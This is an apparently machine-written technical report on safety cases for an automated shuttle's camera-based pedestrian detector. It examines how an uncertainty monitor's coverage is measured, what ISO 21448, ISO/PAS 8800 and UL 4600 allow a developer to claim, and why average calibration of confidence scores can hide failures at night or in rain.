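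The shuttle's developer also uses uncertainty to choose images for retraining, which is a further reason to expect this effect, because retraining removes the failures that the monitor is good at catching. Suppose the detector has 100 hazardous failures in a given period and the monitor flags 90. Retraining on the flagged images eliminates 80 of those 90, so 20 failures remain, of which the monitor flags 10. The detector now has a fifth as many hazardous failures, but coverage has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. Ignoring false alarms, and with a fallback that works 95% of the time, the number of harmful events falls from 14.5 to 10.5. Using the old coverage figure in the safety case would give 2.9. The developer therefore needs to measure coverage again for each new version of the detector, using the failures that remain.

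## What ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 allow a monitor to claim

A developer who has measured a monitor's coverage still has to fit the figure into a safety case that an assessor will accept. Three documents set many of the conditions for automated vehicles. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. They affect what a developer has to show before claiming a coverage figure, but none of them sets a minimum, so the shuttle's developer cannot look up whether 90% is enough.

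A developer who claims to follow either ISO document must meet only its requirements, which are marked with "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation, and an informative annex adds explanations and examples but no requirements. A developer can therefore conform without using a technique from an informative annex, and using one does not by itself count toward conformity. All three documents are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer's contract makes them binding.

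### ISO 21448: the monitor as a change to the function

ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 as a full International Standard in June 2022. It replaced ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary specification that ISO has withdrawn, so a safety case should no longer cite the 2019 text. The 2022 edition extends the scope to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on operation. According to its contents list, the main clauses end on page 57 and four informative annexes fill the next 120 pages.

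ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Heavy rain is a known hazardous scenario for the shuttle. A pedestrian behind a glass bus shelter that reflects the headlights might be an unknown one, if nobody on the team has thought of it. The developer has to evaluate the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, which the standard covers in separate clauses.

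For the shuttle, the developer starts under Clause 6 by identifying a hazard, such as driving on towards a pedestrian, and setting an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The developer then looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions under Clause 7. If the shuttle's response to one of these conditions is unacceptable, the developer changes the function under Clause 8 and then tests the result. Clause 8 has separate headings for modifying the system, restricting the function and handing over authority.

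An uncertainty monitor fits this scheme. Adding it modifies the system, and slowing to 10 km/h after an alarm restricts the function. The shuttle has no driver to take over, but it could call a remote operator, whose role the standard also covers. The ISO definition of a fallback includes a response to a detected functional insufficiency, and one of its examples is a sensor blocked by ice. The definition does not require the insufficiency to appear as a fault, so an alarm from an uncertainty estimate can also start a fallback.

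The monitor also changes how the detector's weakness is classified under the standard. A single-point functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it, while a multiple-point functional insufficiency does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements. The detector's tendency to miss dark coats in the rain is single-point without a monitor. Adding one makes it multiple-point, because the shuttle then drives on at full speed only if the monitor also fails to raise an alarm.

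ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant with a camera that detects driver inattention. Harm requires an inattentive driver, one triggering condition that makes the vehicle follow a wrong path, and another that stops the camera from detecting the inattention. The shuttle's detector and monitor, however, use the same camera, so a film of water on the lens could activate both insufficiencies. Calling the insufficiency "multiple-point" would then be correct but would show very little about the remaining risk.

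ISO 21448 allows a developer to claim credit for the monitor in heavy rain. Clause 10, which covers known scenarios, includes a step for the integrated system. The developer can test the detector, monitor and fallback together under this clause and compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criterion.

### Why a quiet monitor does not show that unknown hazards are rare

Clause 11 covers unknown hazardous scenarios. Few alarms from the monitor in scenes nobody anticipated may not show that such scenes are rare, although a developer could argue that they do and use the monitor as evidence here as well.

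That argument fails because the number of alarms depends on two unknown quantities, the number of hazardous failures per hour in unknown scenarios (*u*) and the share of them that the monitor flags (*c*ᵤ). The log contains only the flagged failures, *u*·*c*ᵤ per hour, and omits the *u*(1 − *c*ᵤ) per hour that the monitor misses.

Suppose the shuttles drive for 1,000 hours and the log contains two alarms that turn out to be real failures in unanticipated scenes, a rate of 0.002 per hour. If the monitor flags 90% of such failures, the total rate is about 0.0022 per hour and the rate of silent failures is about 0.00022. If it flags 20%, the total rate is 0.01 per hour and the rate of silent failures is 0.008, which is 36 times as high, yet the log would look the same. A log with no alarms is even less informative, because a perfectly safe route and a useless monitor would both produce one.

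The coverage figure for rain cannot establish whether the monitor will flag conditions the developer did not anticipate, because the developer already knew about rain. Withholding some conditions from the monitor's development and testing it on them later gives better evidence. But the developer has to choose those conditions, and they may be easier to flag than the ones nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448 defines a validation target, a value used to argue that the vehicle meets its acceptance criterion. One example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The required length depends on the criterion. If hazardous behaviour occurs at random at a rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To rule out a rate of one occurrence per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires about 30,000 hours.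 Ten shuttles each driving 12 hours a day would need 250 days.

A developer can use the monitor to justify a shorter run only if the monitor and fallback are as effective in unknown scenarios as the calculation assumes. If they prevent 90% of the harm from all failures, including those in unknown scenarios, the detector alone may fail ten times as often, and 3,000 hours without a hazardous detector failure would be enough. If they prevent only 20% of the harm in unknown scenarios, the same 3,000 hours would still be compatible with 8 hazardous events in 10,000 hours, eight times the criterion.

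The longer run avoids this problem because it tests the whole vehicle with the monitor switched on. The result already includes any benefit from the monitor, so it needs no separate figure for coverage. However, it applies only to the roads, weather and software version in the run, so a run in a dry summer would not be enough for a shuttle that will also drive in November. ISO notes that validation targets depend on the target market and the operational scenarios, and that one acceptance criterion may need several targets.

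Clause 13 extends the work into operation, with topics to observe in the field and a process for resolving problems. For the shuttle, the topics could include missed detections that raised no alarm, which the operator might find by comparing the camera's output with another sensor's afterwards. Field observation is the most promising use of the monitor for unknown scenarios, because each unexplained alarm may reveal one that the team can investigate. The alarms cannot show how many others remain.

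### What ISO 21448 contains on machine learning

ISO 21448 applies to functional insufficiencies in AI-based algorithms, but most of its requirements do not depend on the technology. Its guidance on neural networks is in Annex D.2, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists as "Implications for Machine Learning". Annex D is informative, so a developer can use it to explain a choice of method but cannot cite it as a requirement that the monitor has met.

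A note to the document's definition of a "scene" describes what a vehicle perceives as an incomplete and uncertain projection of the real situation, and the bibliography lists two papers on estimating uncertainty in neural networks with Bayesian methods. Neither the note nor the references require a developer to estimate a network's uncertainty, and neither supports a particular amount of credit for doing so.

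### ISO/PAS 8800: the monitor needs requirements of its own

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full International Standard is ready. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. It therefore focuses on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument, which for the shuttle would form part of the safety case.

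The specification applies wherever a developer may allocate safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism. The shuttle's detector does the first and its monitor the second. Using the estimate to pick images for retraining places no safety requirement on it. Once the developer claims in the safety case that the estimate prevents collisions, the estimate must meet a safety requirement, and the developer has to treat the monitor as an AI system with its own requirements and evidence.

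A developer therefore cannot argue that the detector is the risky AI component and the monitor is simply the protection around it. The monitor may have learned from the same data as the detector, and it has functional insufficiencies too. A separate rain sensor with a fixed threshold, by contrast, contains no AI, so the developer could assess it under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the "shall" requirements while working through a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. Several of them matter for a monitor:

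- Each refined safety requirement must trace back to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
- An argument must support the effectiveness of the chosen measures.
- Test cases for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria.
- The developer must report to the team responsible for the wider system if the AI meets its requirements for only part of its input space.
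- The developer must identify safety requirements that support the measures for keeping the AI safe in operation.

For the shuttle, a suitable requirement might read, "In rain of 4 to 10 mm per hour, the monitor shall raise an alarm for at least 90% of hazardous misses while the pedestrian is still at least 20 metres away." Unlike "the monitor detects uncertain images", this specifies the rain intensity and the distance. The distance is based on the about 19 metres the shuttle travels while it reacts and slows to 10 km/h. A second requirement would limit false alarms.

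The pass/fail criterion also determines how much evidence the claim needs. If the test cases are independent and the monitor flags every hazardous miss, the developer needs 29 misses to support 90% coverage with 95% confidence, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the monitor fails to flag three, the developer needs 76. The earlier example had one hazardous miss in 1,000 hours of heavy rain, so collecting 29 on the road would take about 29,000 hours. Most of the cases will have to come from staged tests or simulation, and the developer will have to argue that these resemble real road conditions.

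The duty to report limits would apply if, for example, the monitor flagged 95% of hazardous misses on a clean lens but 60% on a wet one. The vehicle team could then add a lens wiper or exclude some rain conditions from the ODD.

### Where ISO/PAS 8800 mentions uncertainty

Clause 9.5.2, "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty", is in the main body of the specification. It is about deriving requirements for supervised machine learning, although its title could suggest that a network must report its uncertainty. Its subject seems closer to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, the doubt about whether an argument is complete. A developer who cites 9.5.2 to support an uncertainty monitor should show which requirement the monitor helps to meet.

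The neighbouring clauses cover the main parts of such a requirement. Clause 9.5.3 refines the definition of the input space, which for the monitor includes rain intensity and the state of the lens. Clause 9.5.4 restricts output insufficiencies, which for a monitor would be missed, late and false alarms. Clause 9.5.5 concerns metrics and thresholds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that the specification recommends deriving requirements partly from functional insufficiencies found during operation. A miss without an alarm in the shuttle's first winter could therefore lead to a new requirement.

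Clauses 8.5 to 8.7 cover, in turn, the argument's context and the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the resulting argument. For the shuttle, 90% coverage is a quantitative target. The qualitative argument has to explain why the uncertainty estimate should rise when rain hides a pedestrian, and why the same rain would not disable the monitor. Without that explanation, an assessor has little reason to expect 90% coverage outside the test set.

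Clause 14.6 covers measures, including technical ones, that keep the AI system safe during operation, so a runtime monitor fits most naturally there. Other parts of Clause 14 cover field data, the validation of a retrained model and repeated evaluation of the assurance argument. Each retraining of the shuttle's detector calls for a new coverage measurement, which would belong in those parts.

### The informative annexes of ISO/PAS 8800

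All eight annexes of the specification are informative. Annex B gives an example assurance argument for an AI system. In the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024, this annex also covers assurance claim points, which are places in an argument where the developer adds a second argument for trusting a particular step. The draft has examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence.

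The shuttle's developer could attach one to the assumption about rain on the route, one to the step from monitor coverage to fewer collisions, and one to the log of hazardous misses. An assessor who doubts the 90% can then point to the step that needs more work.

Annex D discusses safety-related properties of AI systems in two pages, and Annex G describes architectural and development measures. The August 2024 draft puts "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models" at G.4.4, under the heading "Training safety measures", and environmental monitoring in a separate part, G.5. This placement suggests that the draft treats calibration mainly as a way for developers to improve a model before release, rather than as proof that an alarm will work on the road.

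The published specification keeps Annex G, with the same title and informative status. Its contents list stops at the annex level, so a developer should check that G.4.4 kept its number before citing it. The advice is informative whatever its number, so a developer who calibrates the shuttle's detector would still have to give the assessor an argument for the effect of calibration.

### Where the target comes from

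Hazard and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that it presupposes a completed safety analysis and a set of system-level requirements. The main objection to the specification, raised in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), is that developers often lack these. According to that paper, the specification assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for systems that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

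The objection matters for the shuttle because the 90% figure is this kind of component target. If the developer chose it because the monitor happened to achieve it, the requirement is traceable but arbitrary. The developer could connect the figure to a crash rate using the hazardous misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues, or work backwards from the formula for residual risk, as long as there is evidence for the failure rate and the harm from false alarms. The developer can use ISO/PAS 8800 to show that the monitor meets its target, but has to justify the target some other way.

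### UL 4600: any claim that survives assessment

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, and its third edition dates from 2023. The evaluation focuses on the safety case. The standard contains prompt elements, which are topics and potential problems that the developer has to consider in the safety case, but it sets no pass/fail thresholds for vehicle performance. Some prompt elements are mandatory, while the developer may leave others out, in some cases only with a reason. For example, a vehicle without machine learning has no training data to discuss.

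The 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 covers perception in Clause 8.4 and machine learning in Clause 8.5. UL has revised the standard since, so a safety case should take its clause numbers and wording from the third edition. Both topics apply to the shuttle. For perception, the developer has to address missed objects and false detections, and for machine learning, the network's data and robustness. An uncertainty monitor can help with both, but the standard does not require one.

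This makes UL 4600 the most flexible of the three documents. A developer may claim 90% coverage, 60% or none, and may support the claim with road tests, simulation or a separate sensor. But following the standard does not settle whether the figure is good enough, because an argument could mention every prompt and still be weak. The prompts mainly help developers avoid forgetting something, for example that the monitor and detector share a camera.

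The outcome therefore depends heavily on the independent assessment that the standard requires. Because there is no set threshold, two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same monitor. A developer can reduce that risk by agreeing with the assessor, before the tests, on what counts as a hazardous miss and how many silent ones would defeat the claim.

UL 4600 also makes SPIs a central part of the safety case. For the shuttle, the obvious SPI is the share of hazardous misses in heavy rain that occur without an alarm, with a threshold of 10%, but it would be almost useless in a small fleet because such misses are rare. Ten shuttles that each drive 300 hours a year in heavy rain would have about three hazardous misses a year at the earlier rate. If coverage fell from 90% to 50%, the expected number of silent misses would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 a year, and the operator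 might need several years to notice.

Late braking in the rain happens more often than hazardous misses and gives an earlier warning. If each shuttle brakes late once in 20 hours of heavy rain, the fleet produces 150 events a year. If the share with a prior alarm fell from 90% to 50%, the number of events without one would rise from 15 to 75 a year, which should be visible within a few months. The operator then needs evidence that the monitor behaves similarly before late braking and before a hazardous miss. Otherwise the SPI could stay within its threshold even when the claim it is meant to check has become false.

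### Standards in preparation

No published international standard sets requirements for uncertainty estimates in AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on one, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024). They registered the project on 6 August 2024, and it was still at the registration stage at the end of May 2026. BSI's proposal for it, under the same title, argues that training data often cannot represent the whole domain of use and that good uncertainty estimates can improve runtime monitoring. It also calls for objectively verifiable criteria, which an assessor of the shuttle's monitor lacks today.

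The German national document DIN SPEC 92005, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has clauses on calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence, and it includes traffic-sign recognition as a use case. According to its scope, which the AI Standards Hub (2024) reproduces, it sets no uncertainty criteria for assistance systems or for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The shuttle's developer could borrow its vocabulary and calibration methods, but it is not a good basis for the safety case because finding a pedestrian in front of a moving vehicle is very close to the use it excludes.

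ISO is also replacing ISO/PAS 8800, though the 2024 specification is still the published version. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. It first planned another specification in two parts, but dropped that plan and closed the proposal for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) on 16 March. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for all types of AI. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning, so any detailed requirement on uncertainty estimates would probably appear there.

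ISO 21448 is also under revision. A working draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), went out for study on 3 July 2026. A separate project began on 2 June to produce a technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), with worked applications. An example with a runtime monitor would be particularly useful in that report.

ISO/TS 5083, on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, is further along. ISO/PAS 8800 listed it as under preparation in December 2024, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists it as a 2025 technical specification. According to ISO, Annex B of the specification applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, and the specification as a whole is one of the documents a developer can use for the hazard and risk analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. The shuttle's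 developer would probably need ISO/TS 5083 for the vehicle's target and ISO/PAS 8800 for the monitor's share of it.

### What regulation adds

The UN rules of June 2026 require a manufacturer seeking approval to present a safety case, but only in countries that put the rules into effect. The draft regulation is no more specific about figures than the three standards, so an authority would have to judge the shuttle's monitor on the manufacturer's argument and evidence.

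A developer can therefore conform to all three standards and still fail to get the 90% accepted. The table shows how each document treats five claims the shuttle's developer might make.

| Claim | ISO 21448:2022 | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | UL 4600, third edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor and fallback reduce the risk in heavy rain. | Permits the claim and requires an evaluation of the remaining risk in this known scenario. | Permits the claim and requires an argument that the measures are effective. | Permits the claim if the argument and evidence hold up in an independent assessment. |
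| The monitor flags 90% of hazardous misses in heavy rain. | Sets no coverage figure. The acceptance criterion applies to the remaining risk. | Requires a safety requirement for the monitor and tests with pass/fail criteria. The target comes from the vehicle-level analysis. | Sets no threshold. The developer has to justify the figure. |
| Few alarms show that unknown hazards are rare. | Requires a separate evaluation of unknown scenarios, which an alarm count cannot replace. | Requires tests across the specified input space, which may still leave out unknown conditions. | Leaves the argument to the developer. The assessor can reject it because silent failures leave no alarm. |
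| Calibrated scores justify credit for the monitor. | Gives its guidance on machine learning in an informative annex, with no credit for calibration. | Lists calibration in an informative annex of the 2024 draft. The developer still has to show its effect on risk. | Allows calibration as evidence but leaves its weight to the argument and the assessor. |
| The coverage figure still holds after a year of service. | Requires field monitoring and a process for resolving problems. | Covers repeated evaluation of the argument and new validation after retraining. | Requires SPIs that check the claims in the safety case. |

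## Why calibration on average is not enough

None of the three standards gives a developer credit simply because the detector's scores are calibrated, so the shuttle's developer has to argue for what calibration contributes. Scores are calibrated on average if, for every score *s*,

P( correct | score = *s* ) = *s*

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula pools every box in the test data, whatever the weather or time of day. Calibration within a condition *g*, such as night or heavy rain, requires the same agreement among the boxes from that condition alone:

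P( correct | score = *s*, *g* ) = *s*

Suppose the shuttle's test log contains 1,000 detections scored 0.9. Of the 900 made in daylight, 846 (94%) are correct. Of the 100 made at night, 54 (54%) are correct. Overall, 90% are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated on average. At night, however, planning software that allows for a 10% error rate would face an error rate of 46%.

The night figure could be worse without changing the average. If every daylight box were correct and every night box wrong, the total would still be 900 out of 1,000. The average also depends on the mix of day and night images. At the original day and night accuracies, if half of the boxes came from night images, only 74% of those scored 0.9 would be correct.

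Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, warn that overestimated uncertainty elsewhere can offset underestimated uncertainty in safety-critical scenes. They suggest calculating the calibration error separately for the critical scenes. A claim about the risk to pedestrians at night therefore needs the calibration error for night scenes.

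The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort detections into bins by score, find the gap between the mean score and the share of correct detections in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. This treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but overconfidence is the main concern for a safety claim. If 54% of the night boxes scored 0.9 were correct, the shuttle would rely on boxes that are often wrong. If 97% were correct, it would slow down more often than necessary, which delays trips and adds some risk of a rear-end collision.

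Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, measured how much an average can hide. They tested detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Adjusting one detector's scores without regard to the box brought its average error down to 1.3%. When they also divided the boxes by width and height, the error was 10.7%, hardly better than the 11.4% before the adjustment. An adjustment that took box size into account reduced it to 4.7%. (The 1.3% is not directly comparable with the other three figures, because dividing the data more finely changes the measure.)

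An adjustment based only on the score must treat all boxes scored 0.9 alike, so it would apply the same correction to the shuttle's day and night boxes with that score. But detectors can perform very differently in the dark. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and found that detection performance fell by up to 62.9% at night.

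### What counts as a correct box

Testers usually count a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box an annotator drew around the object. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a common threshold is 0.5.

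Raising the overlap required to count a box as correct turns some correct boxes into errors without changing their confidence scores. For the Faster R-CNN detector, Küppers and colleagues found an average calibration error of 19.2% at an overlap threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75. A claim that a detector is calibrated means little unless it specifies the threshold.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) objects to the all-or-nothing rule. In one of the paper's images, the boxes around two cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the ideal scores are 1 and 0, although both cars are there. The paper proposes that the score should match the IoU, so the ideal scores become 0.74 and 0.48. The planning software can then use the score to judge how well the box fits, but the score is no longer the probability that a pedestrian is present. The developer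 has to decide whether the monitor needs the measure of fit or the probability.

The same error in pixels also reduces IoU more for small objects. If a box of the right size is *w* pixels wide and lies *d* pixels too far to one side, its IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). A person half a metre wide might appear 33 pixels wide at 15 metres and 5 pixels wide at 100 metres. A shift of two pixels gives an IoU of 0.89 for the near person and 0.43 for the distant one. Only the distant box counts as wrong, although its error of 20 cm hardly matters at that distance.

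Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, found this effect in infrared images from drones, where people appear tiny. Of the boxes that failed an IoU threshold of 0.5 and could not have belonged to another person, 83.8% counted as correct under a measure based on the distance between boxes. Training a detector to match its scores to the IoU rule made its calibration worse. Pedestrians in front of a shuttle appear much larger, so the effect there should be smaller except at long range.

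A box can also pass the overlap test and be dangerous. Suppose the shuttle's software estimates distance from the height of the box. A box that is 20% too short but otherwise exact has an IoU of 0.8, so it counts as correct. From that box, the software would estimate that a pedestrian 16 metres away is 20 metres away. The shuttle needs about 19 metres to react and slow to 10 km/h, so it would appear to have enough room when it does not.

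The safety case therefore needs a definition of "correct" based on how the shuttle uses the bounding box. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist might not count as an error if the shuttle gives both the same space. Placing either four metres too far away should count as an error, whatever the IoU.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless as an alarm

An alarm compares the score with a threshold, so it works only if wrong outputs usually score lower than right ones. This property is called ranking, and neither it nor calibration guarantees the other. The following invented detectors each output 1,000 boxes, 900 of them correct.

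| Detector | Score of the 900 correct boxes | Score of the 100 wrong boxes | Average calibration error | Best alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Flags every box or none |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | about 0.10 | A threshold of 0.97 flags all 100 wrong boxes and no correct ones |

Detector A is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. Detector B works perfectly as an alarm even though it is badly miscalibrated, since its boxes scored 0.95 are never correct.

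Developers often calibrate a trained detector by passing its scores through a fixed, increasing function. This changes the scores but not their order, so an alarm with a suitably adjusted threshold flags the same boxes as before. A developer could reduce the calibration error from 10% to 1% this way without catching any more failures.

Separate curves for day and night do change the order. In the shuttle's log, the boxes scored 0.9 would become 0.94 in daylight and 0.54 at night. An alarm at 0.6 would then flag all 100 night boxes, of which 46 are wrong, and none of the 54 wrong daylight boxes. But a light sensor would produce the same alarms. The developer can learn from calibration within a condition how often the detector is wrong at night, but still needs a signal that separates the wrong night boxes from the correct ones.

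Sicking and colleagues recommend choosing an uncertainty estimator for its use. A passive component, which only collects information, can tolerate errors in single scenes if its estimates are accurate on average. An active component, which triggers a change in behaviour, needs accurate estimates in individual critical scenes, and a slight overestimate of uncertainty can provide a safety margin. They list calibration separately from the ability to support later decisions, which requires the estimate to correlate strongly with the actual errors. Such an estimate is often useful even if it is poorly calibrated.

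The shuttle therefore needs different evidence for different uses of its uncertainty estimates. The count of unusual scenes across the fleet needs estimates that are right on average. The alarm needs good ranking in each condition where a failure could hurt somebody. Planning software that treats 0.9 as a probability, for instance to combine the camera with another sensor, needs calibration within those same conditions.

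Good ranking does not guarantee good monitor coverage. Testers often measure ranking as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong output, in which the wrong output scores lower. Suppose 95 of 100 wrong outputs are harmless and score below every correct output, while the other five are hazardous and score above every correct output. The ranking figure is 95%, but an alarm that never flags a correct output misses all five hazardous ones, so its coverage is zero.

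Coverage also depends on whether the alarm comes early enough to act on, which neither calibration nor ranking measures. Both apply only to boxes the detector reports, so they don't account for objects it misses. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a drawback of several calibration measures for detectors.

### Unreliable confidence as a safety concern

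In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch list nine reasons why neural networks in vehicle perception can be unsafe or hard to assess, including "unreliable confidence information". They regard reliable confidence as vital to a safety argument because a vehicle could respond to low confidence by relying more on other sensors, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing over to a driver. But networks tend to be overconfident, and a common type can produce arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from its training data.

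They discuss calibration as one way to reduce the problem, but don't settle how a developer can tell whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for automated driving. This is difficult partly because the expected calibration error depends on the number of bins used to group the scores. Suppose half of the boxes score 0.85 and 80% of these are correct, while the other half score 0.95 and all are correct. In a single bin, the mean score and the share of correct boxes are both 0.90, so the error is zero. With a separate bin for each score, the error is five percentage points.

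The maximum calibration error reports the largest gap in any bin, so gaps at different scores cannot cancel each other out. It would still not reveal the shuttle's problem at night, because the day and night boxes all score 0.9 and fall into the same bin, where the gap is zero.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and broadened this one to "uncertainty quantification challenges". They point out that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the detector can, and that calibration degrades on data outside the training distribution. Softmax scores also cover only a fixed set of classes. If the detector's classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", all the probability is divided among those three even when the object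 is a shopping trolley.

Neither paper says how low calibration error must be for confidence to be reliable. Willers and colleagues hope that standards will eventually set such thresholds, which they say developers often cannot derive analytically. An assessor can use the two lists to check whether the developer has considered the problem, but not to decide how much credit the shuttle's monitor deserves.

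### Parked cars and pedestrians

Both papers also criticise performance measures that ignore safety. Willers and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this miss the same as one directly in front of the car. Yet the car would take a minute to cover the distance, and at ten images per second the detector would have another 600 chances to find the person.

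The same problem affects calibration, because distant parked cars can outnumber nearby pedestrians. Suppose 900 of the boxes scored 0.9 are distant parked cars and 100 are pedestrians within 20 metres. Before retraining, 88% of the car boxes and 90% of the pedestrian boxes are correct. Afterwards, the figures are 90% and 80%. If the developer measures the gap between score and accuracy for each group, then averages the gaps weighted by number of boxes, the error falls from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The detector appears better calibrated, but the number of wrong pedestrian boxes has risen from 10 to 20.

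Measuring each group separately is therefore of little use if the developer averages the results. Abrecht and colleagues explain that risk combines the frequency of an event with its severity. Test data can reflect frequency, but somebody has to assign the severity. A developer could weight pedestrians more heavily, but an assessor might reasonably ask why one pedestrian should count as much as 50 parked cars rather than 500. Reporting the pedestrian figure separately, with its own limit, avoids having to justify such a weight.

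Willers and colleagues propose, roughly, that the detector must either find every safety-relevant object or give a low confidence value to indicate that it might be wrong. They would also treat a miss as more serious if it lasts for several images, as Salay and colleagues do in their misperception patterns. For the shuttle, "relevant" could mean any road user it might reach before it can slow down. That would include a parked car whose door is opening into the lane, but not one on the far side of a car park.

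### How finely to divide the conditions

An obvious objection to requiring calibration within conditions is that conditions can always be divided further. Night includes rainy nights, which include rainy nights with a wet lens, and so on. Abrecht and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can specify the ODD in arbitrary detail, because the possible combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels. In the extreme case, every image is its own condition. Each box is then either right or wrong, so only scores of 1 and 0 could be calibrated, and the detector's scores would have to identify every one of its errors.

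Stopping early also has a drawback, because a score can be calibrated for each condition separately but miscalibrated when two of them occur together. The table shows how many boxes are correct among 10,000 hypothetical detections scored 0.9.

| | Dry | Rain | Dry and rain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 7,254 of 8,100 (89.6%) | 846 of 900 (94%) | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) |
| Night | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
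| Day and night together | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |

The score is exactly right for day, night, dry weather and rain taken separately, but on rainy nights barely half of the boxes are correct. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because each further division leaves fewer boxes to test. Küppers and colleagues divided the score and two properties of the box into eight ranges each, which gave 512 cells. When they divided the score and four properties into five ranges each, they had 3,125 cells and ignored those with fewer than eight detections.

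A safety case does not need calibration in every conceivable condition, because the hazard analysis produces a finite list of triggering conditions and the developer has to support the claims about those. Sicking and colleagues turn each quantitative requirement into an acceptance criterion with three parts: the data it applies to, a measure of quality and a threshold. For the shuttle, one criterion might cover road users within 30 metres on rainy nights and require that at least 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 or higher be correct.

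*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that statistical guarantees within groups need only a group label for each image, such as "rain" or "fog". It adds that nobody had yet applied such guarantees to a detector's confidence threshold in different weather.

This reply works for known conditions, provided the developer can justify where the list stops. Rainy nights belong on the list because headlights reflect off wet roads, a physical reason to expect more errors than in rain or darkness alone. A cluster of errors in the test data would be another reason to divide a condition further. If the assessor names a plausible subdivision that the developer has not tested, such as rainy nights with a dirty lens, the developer can test it, exclude it from the ODD or give up the credit claimed for it.

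The reply does not extend to unknown triggering conditions, which are missing from the list by definition.

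## What evidence of calibration under changed conditions could be accepted

The meaning of a confidence score of 0.9 depends on the data used to compare scores with outcomes. Suppose the shuttle's detector outputs 1,000 boxes scored 0.9 on dry roads, and 900 of them are correct. Over the same distance in the rain, blurring of people and cars halves the number of correct boxes with that score to 450, while reflections on the wet road triple the number of wrong ones from 100 to 300. Only 60% of the boxes scored 0.9 are now correct, although the network is unchanged.

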